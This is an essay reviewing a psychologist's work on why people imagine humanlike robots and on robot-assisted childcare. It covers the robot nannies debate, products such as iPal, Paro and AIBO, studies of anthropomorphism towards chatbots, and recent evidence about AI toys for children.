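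In 2017 she answered that talk and stories had made it so. In the later paper she adds that the image survives because it meets a deep need. That need may be a wish for immortality, which the psychoanalyst Otto Rank saw in the doubles of myth and literature. Or people may need to see themselves from outside, as Jacques Lacan said infants do in the mirror. Jones calls this part of the paper speculative. It brings her closer to Jung than she was in 2017, because it traces the stories to a need that all people share.

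### Evidence for a projective bias

A rival account, proposed by Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo in 2007, is easier to test. It holds that three factors make people more likely to anthropomorphise: knowledge about humans that comes readily to mind and seems to apply, a wish to understand a thing and deal with it effectively, and a lack of social connection. If this is right, lonely people should anthropomorphise more, and *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) cites research finding that they do. In *Anthropomorphism of Robots* (2019), Crowell, Deska and colleagues used the theory to predict that people would anthropomorphise a humanoid robot more than a non-humanoid one, and that they would also anthropomorphise a robot more if they believed it made its own decisions.

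Jones does not dispute the three-factor theory, but she objects that it explains reactions to things people can see and hear, and not why they have told stories about humanlike machines for millennia. The objection is fair, but she proposes no measurement of her own and names no finding that would count against her view. She says the concept of "unconscious bias" is justified because it opens up matters that existing theories leave out. That would be enough if the term were only a label, but it makes a claim about how minds work, which needs evidence.

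Phillips and de Visser (2026), in *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference*, list a dozen measures for related questions, including a 30-item questionnaire on how readily someone attributes emotions, intentions and free will to technology, nature and animals. The questionnaire measures a tendency that people have before they meet a robot, though only as far as they are willing to report it. Jones's own analogy suggests another test, asking people who have seen many films about robots and people who have seen hardly any to draw a robot. If only the first group drew humanoids, storytelling would be the better explanation.

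The closest recent evidence is about large language models, the systems behind chatbots. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 470 American adults to watch no video or one of three short videos, which presented the models as machines, tools or companions. Everyone then rated, on a seven-point scale, how far the models have each of 40 mental capacities, such as having intentions or feeling tired. People who watched the companion video gave an average rating of 2.76, compared with 2.40 in the other groups. The difference remained when the researchers left out the five capacities mentioned in the video, and it appeared again nine months later in a new sample of 604 people.

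This supports what Jones says about talk, since five minutes of it changed what people believed about a technology they could have tried for themselves. Participants were reporting beliefs they knew they had, so the result doesn't show an unconscious bias. Nor did they believe the technology was very humanlike. Their ratings of its emotional capacities averaged 2.15 after the companion video and 1.62 otherwise. If people generally expect machines to be like themselves, they didn't report it here.

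Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, studied people's reactions to a chatbot during use. Their 115 participants, mostly young adults in the Los Angeles area, had more than 2,000 interactions with it while the researchers varied its instructions. For about half of them, the researchers adjusted its warmth and competence. Going from the least to the most warmth raised ratings of its human-likeness by 1.3 points out of seven, while competence made no significant difference. These results concern reactive anthropomorphism and don't show what people expected before the first message.

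### Reading feelings and having them

The other participants talked to a chatbot that displayed higher or lower levels of two kinds of empathy. Jones had drawn much the same distinction between kinds of empathy in her 2018 World Economic Forum article on Philip K. Dick's *Do Androids Dream of Electric Sheep?* In the novel, only an empathy test can expose an android, but the humans need machines to maintain their own empathy. An "empathy machine" lets them share the pain of someone they treat almost as a religious figure, and they look after artificial animals because the real ones have nearly died out. When the hero, Deckard, brings home a toad he believes is real, his wife discovers it's a fake and buys artificial flies to feed it.

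Jones points out that scientists who talk of robots with empathy usually mean cognitive empathy, the capacity to understand what others believe, feel and intend. It doesn't involve sympathy or compassion. Pepper, a humanoid robot that attracted attention in 2015 for reading people's emotional expressions, need not feel anything itself. Understanding other minds also makes deception possible, and Dick's androids use deception to pass as human. In 2010 a robot car called ROVIO tricked its opponent at hide-and-seek, but an expert said this fell far short of the human ability to deceive because it worked only for that task.

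In 2018 Jones saw a "huge gap" between robots and humans in empathy. The gap has narrowed for cognitive empathy, which consists in reading people and responding well. Kadambi and colleagues cite studies in which AI systems sometimes answered patients' questions with more empathy than physicians did. In their own experiment, a chatbot seemed more human to users both when it showed cognitive empathy and when it appeared to share their feelings, but only cognitive empathy increased their trust. The researchers nevertheless say that such systems lack the emotional make-up behind human empathy.

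## Robots sold as companions and carers

Companies selling robots have sometimes claimed that their products have feelings, which researchers deny. In autumn 2016 Avatar Mind, which makes a child-sized humanoid called iPal, said on its website that the robot was not a cold machine and "is happy when your child is happy". Jones saved the page and discussed it in an essay on robot-assisted childcare, published online in 2018. Because few families had such a robot, she asked what people were learning about these robots before meeting one.

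Jones uses "apperception" to mean making sense of something new by fitting it into ideas one already has. A parent who reads about a robot nanny, for example, understands it through existing beliefs about nannies, machines and what small children need.

Jones examined a collection of web pages, including newspaper articles, technology blogs and company sites. She read most of the pages she cites in August and September 2017, and returned to iPal's site several times to see what had changed. The main text gives neither the number of pages nor the search terms. She found that most pages were about what the technology could do and few drew on psychology, but without a count, readers can't check how lopsided the collection was. She suggests the imbalance arose because companies advertise and enthusiasts blog, while child psychologists had little reason to write about products that were still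 rare.

Even so, she thinks the imbalance creates an "illusion of expertise". Readers who find page after page by people who know about motors and speech recognition may assume that those people also know about children. Some of the information was also false. A Japan Times article about a robotic system for leading preschool children across a street, which included a drone, was an April Fools' joke, though it quoted a named team leader. Jones found it hard to distinguish at a glance from the newspaper's genuine report, the following year, on a robot that monitors babies' breathing while they nap.

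### The robot nannies debate

The British press took up the subject in 2008, when the roboticist Noel Sharkey warned at a science festival that parents could too easily leave their children with a robot and watch them on a computer screen. In *The crying shame of robot nannies*, Sharkey and Sharkey (2010) developed the warning into an argument based on attachment theory, which deals with the emotional bond between an infant and its main carer.

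A secure bond depends on a carer who notices a baby's signals and responds to them appropriately. Making a robot respond promptly, for instance by giggling whenever a child pats its head, is much easier than making it respond appropriately. A child may cry because she has lost a toy or because somebody has abused her, and correctly classifying her face as sad isn't enough to determine what she needs. Babies whose carers keep misreading them tend to form insecure attachments. Sharkey and Sharkey conclude that a child left mainly with a robot would form an insecure attachment at best, and would more probably develop an attachment disorder.

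They had no direct evidence, because it would be unethical to have robots raise children as an experiment. The nearest substitute was Harry Harlow's work in the 1950s with baby monkeys. The monkeys clung to a cloth-covered dummy and explored more bravely when it was there, but they grew up rocking their bodies and behaving oddly with other monkeys. A dummy is a poor model of a responsive robot, and just letting the dummy swing from the ceiling was enough to make the monkeys develop more normally. The two authors accept robots in therapy and education and as toys, and they think occasional care by a robot may do no more harm than a few hours of television. They object to long hours with a robot and little human care.

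The journal *Interaction Studies* published the article with replies, and Jones analysed the whole set in her 2016 book. The 29 contributors, who were experts in either robotics or child development, differed in three ways:

- whether they were hopeful or fearful about a future with such robots
- whether they argued from facts or from speculation
- whether they started from the technology or from child psychology

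A writer's position on one of these dimensions did not determine their position on the others. Someone could reject robot nannies for a technical reason, such as doubting that engineers could build them soon, and someone else could start from child psychology and find the risks exaggerated. Jones found no comparable range of views online, where the pages were connected only by appearing in the same search results. The comparison is a little unfair, since a journal that invites replies to an article is bound to get a debate.

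She also criticises the word "nanny" in the Sharkeys' title. It suggests an android Mary Poppins, which readers can easily dismiss as science fiction, and distracts them from the likelier danger that busy parents will come to rely on watching their children remotely. Aristotle, a "smart baby monitor" advertised in 2017, was a speaker and camera with no face. It could soothe a waking baby with a lullaby, read stories aloud and answer a child's questions until the child fell asleep. Jones worries that parents who hand over these routines lose occasions for bonding with their children.

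### From nanny to best friend

Avatar Mind launched iPal mainly in China, for children aged three to eight who might spend a few hours a day alone. Its founder, Jiping Wang, recommended it for the time after school, before parents got home from work. The Guardian's headline quoted Noel Sharkey's reaction, "This is awful". The English-language website promised that iPal would be "your child's best friend" and parents could use a phone to control the robot and check on the child from anywhere.

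By spring 2017 the company had reduced the best-friend page to part of a slide show at the bottom of the English site. It had also removed the page about monitoring a child remotely, although the Chinese version stayed up until early autumn. The claim that iPal was happy when the child was happy remained only in articles that had quoted it. Jones thinks this looks like damage limitation, though she acknowledges that the company was also finding other commercial uses for the robot. The difference between the two sites supports her explanation, because the criticism had come mostly from the English-speaking world.

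She sees the same caution in the names companies choose. In 2005 the Japanese firm NEC announced a "Childcare Robot". Later manufacturers preferred "robot companion" or "home robot" and mentioned childcare less prominently. Mayfield Robotics promoted its robot Kuri as something like a family pet, although Kuri too could read to a child and let parents watch remotely.

The word "companion" implies that the robot is someone, much as talk of love and trust does. It suggests another child, so parents may feel that theirs is not alone. Nobody expects a playmate to replace a parent, so the label also seems to resolve the worry about attachment. Jones is right that a new name cannot settle a question about hours and human contact, since the child may spend just as long with the same machine. Her claim that the industry changed names to avoid that question is less well supported, because it rests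 on a few products and a plausible motive.

### Do carers need the robot?

Jones prefers the phrase "robot-assisted childcare" because it draws attention to the people who are supposed to need assistance. The problem, she writes, is "not the robot, but the necessity of its application". Engineers can find out whether a machine can read a bedtime story, but that doesn't show whether parents need it to, or how it would affect them and their children over the years.

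She uses the term "technological imagination" for the habit of mind that overlooks these questions. She adapted it from the sociologist C. Wright Mills, whose "sociological imagination" means seeing events as evidence of how a society works. The technological imagination means seeing social issues as matters that technology can do something about. If a nursery cannot find enough staff, for example, someone thinking this way asks which robot could watch the children while they nap, rather than why the work is so badly paid.

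Jones finds a related split within robotics that van den Herik, Lamers and Verbeek described in 2011. A society-driven camp thinks society should govern technology, and judges progress by safety, security and supervision. A technology-driven camp thinks technological development runs the world, and its measures of progress are interaction, intelligence and imagination. This split doesn't match Jones's distinction between arguments that start from technology and those that start from psychology. Jim Isaak, of the engineers' association IEEE, warned that strangers could hack a home robot to watch a child, and asked how a court would deal with a robot that injured a child. He belongs with the society-driven camp, but he didn't discuss the child's emotional development.

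Jones's main example of faith in technology is Javier Movellan, who led the preschool project with RUBI. He told Wired in 2010 that parents would let children play with robots once they saw that robots made them "stronger, smarter, happier, more sociable and more affective". Jones objects that his project tested the robot's design and collected no data on such outcomes, though she adds that there was no evidence against him either. She also argues that, on his view, children whose parents can't afford a robot will grow up weaker, duller and sadder. This goes too far, since piano lessons may make some children happier without making the others sad. But if robots did all that Movellan hoped, governments would come under pressure to buy them for every school, and Jones is right to want evidence first.

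In *If it's not broken, don't fix it?*, Jones (2016) had already observed that ethical positions on robots for children were polarised and that neither side had enough evidence. She added that researchers were studying children and robots from so many angles that developmental psychologists would struggle to use the results. She thought well of the "care-receiving robot", which reverses the nanny's role by having children look after or teach the machine, but she had reservations about how researchers had tested it. She wanted a framework that took account of how children develop, what their culture expects of them and why some kinds of research get done rather than others.

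### Paro, Kaspar and robots to love

Paro is a robot seal from the Japanese research institute AIST. Its makers sell it mainly to homes for the elderly, as a substitute where live therapy animals would be hard to keep. A seal was a sensible choice because few people have bad memories of seals, and a confused resident is less likely to mistake the robot for a real pet. It also means Paro doesn't copy any animal people have kept. Jones calls it "a new species, a relationship machine".

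Wada and Shibata found that residents of care homes communicated more with each other when Paro was there, and concluded that it had strengthened their ties. Jones replies that researchers lose sight of the social act itself when they turn such scenes into counts of behaviour. That is a reason to supplement the counts, but a lonely resident who starts talking to her neighbour has still gained something. The finding also fits Jones's account of RUBI. However, Shibata invented Paro, so independent trials would be more convincing.

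Kaspar, the boy-like robot for autistic children, has a similarly limited use. Children play peekaboo and imitation games with it to practise social skills. Jones describes this work without objecting to it, but reports no results. Sharkey and Sharkey, though strong critics of robot nannies, stated more definitely that robots had proved useful in therapy with children, and cited earlier work by Kerstin Dautenhahn, whose team built Kaspar.

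Other writers want much more from a relationship with a robot. David Levy predicted in *Love and Sex with Robots* that loving one would come to seem perfectly normal, and he campaigned for the acceptance of marriage between humans and robots. Sherry Turkle thinks people have such hopes because phones and social media have left them less able to be alone and more willing to accept a machine for company. Jones observes that the romantic vision is conventional, since people imagine their present lives with robots in place of some of the humans.

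Hooman Samani's team took a different approach with its Lovotics robot, whose shape is meant not to remind users of anything they have met before. It is a small white furry dome on wheels, which Jones compares to a tea cosy. The team argues that the robot can generate love between people and machines because it emulates the processes of human affection, and that a society that accepted such machines would enjoy deeper intimacy with them. Jones remarks that cynics might say society has no choice, since the loving machine is coming anyway and "we'd better learn to love it". She could also have objected to the word "emulates", because by her own standard a robot that imitates returning someone's love has not yet taken a stance towards that person.

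The issue is now a practical one in elder care. Bioethics Today's *Heartstrings and Hardware* describes LOVOT, a warm companion robot that coos and follows a person's gaze. The article asks whether LOVOT comforts old people or teaches them to bond with something that cannot reciprocate, though it could well do both.

### Robot dogs and living dogs

In the 2000s researchers used AIBO, Sony's robot dog, to study how children regard such machines. Sharkey and Sharkey describe an experiment by Peter Kahn and colleagues, who gave preschoolers an AIBO and a stuffed dog. About two-thirds of the children credited AIBO with mental states, but they answered very similarly about the stuffed dog. They still mistreated the stuffed dog far more often, 184 times against 39 for AIBO. They may have felt that AIBO was more alive, although they were also warier of it, as a child might be of any object that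 moves by itself.

Gail Melson and colleagues compared children's views of the robot dog AIBO and a living dog. Children were more likely to attribute mental states and moral standing to the living dog, but over 60% attributed them to AIBO too. Jones also cites a 2010 report by Melson that schoolchildren in technology-rich environments were less likely to think a living dog had a right to just treatment and freedom from harm. Melson saw a "disturbing possibility" that getting used to robots might weaken people's relationships with other living beings.

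This is only a possibility, because the finding concerns technology-rich surroundings, which can differ in many ways from other places children grow up, including how often they meet a dog. To show that robot pets were responsible, researchers would have to follow children before and after they got a robot pet.

### Talking toys

Jones wrote in 2018 that the industry was too young for there to be direct evidence for or against robot-assisted childcare. Since then, conversational machines have reached children mainly as toys. Depond (2026), in *L'impact de l'utilisation de jouets dotés d'IA sur le cerveau de nos enfants*, reports that 22 million AI toys were sold worldwide in 2025, 10 million of them labelled educational. A chatbot inside a plush animal has a body, so it fits Jones's definition of a social robot. Jones expected that parents would be persuaded to buy robots by praise for them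 as learning aids. The sales figures show that companies are counting on this, but not that it is why parents buy the toys.

Children may be harder to persuade. UW News' *Curiosity, frustration and antipathy* (2026) describes a study in which University of Washington researchers watched eight children play with AI toys on campus. The children were curious at first and asked introductory questions, then grew frustrated. Schlosser (2026) says in *Kids go from curious to frustrated playing with AI-stuffed toys* that they ended up "outright hostile".

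The study supports Jones's advice not to read too much into children's delight at first meeting a robot. One robot enthusiast had cited that delight in Forbes as proof that children should have robot friends. The study also counts a little against the fear that children will bond with anything that talks back. Jones cites research in which owners of earlier robots typically lost interest after less than ten hours in total, and a child is unlikely to become dangerously attached to a toy they no longer use. But the study observed eight children in a group on a university campus, so it can't show how one child would respond to having the same toy at home every day.

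Most of the public alarm has been about what the toys say. According to toynews-online.biz's *Cute Companions or Hidden Hazards?* (2026), the US Public Interest Research Group found that AI toys could tell children where to find knives or produce sexually explicit material. Amazon, Walmart and Macy's moved to withdraw two of the toys, and California prepared to pause sales of AI chatbot toys for under-16s from 1 January 2027. These dangers are serious, but they are closer to Isaak's worries than to Jones's, because a toy that a manufacturer had trained never to mention knives might still be a child's main company after school.

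Brookings' *Why AI toys shouldn't make the list this holiday season* (2026) raises a more psychological objection, that a good toy is "90% kid and 10% toy" and that AI toys often break this rule. Sharkey and Sharkey had already described the idea behind this rule of thumb. When someone asks what a toy bear thinks, the child makes up the answer and stays in charge of the game, whereas a talking bear supplies its own answer. In terms of the dialogical self, an ordinary bear lets a child try out another position within herself, and she may get less practice at this if the toy talks for itself. Jones does not make this argument, but it follows naturally from her work.

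Psychologists are also easier to find in the public discussion than they were in Jones's collection. In *The Trojan Teddy Bear*, Rosalsky (2026) reports that a leading expert on child development sees real promise in AI toys but fears they will crowd out the human relationships children need most. Jones's description of a conversation dominated by engineers may therefore be out of date, though the expert shares her concern.

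Her question about whether carers need robots has aged better. In *Reframing Robots for Care*, a doctoral thesis at Lund University, Tanqueray (2026) writes that states increasingly rely on informal caregivers, yet developers of AI for care have paid them little attention. Some carers do ask for robots. MIT Media Lab's *making new robot friends* mentions parents who would like a robot babysitter soon, though a researcher in it insists that robots cannot replace teachers or parents. Evers and Farisco, in *Robotic Childcare*, write that studies tend to find people willing to accept social robots in several settings. But a parent who asks for a robot babysitter may be unable to find or afford a human one, and a survey with questions only about robots would not reveal this.
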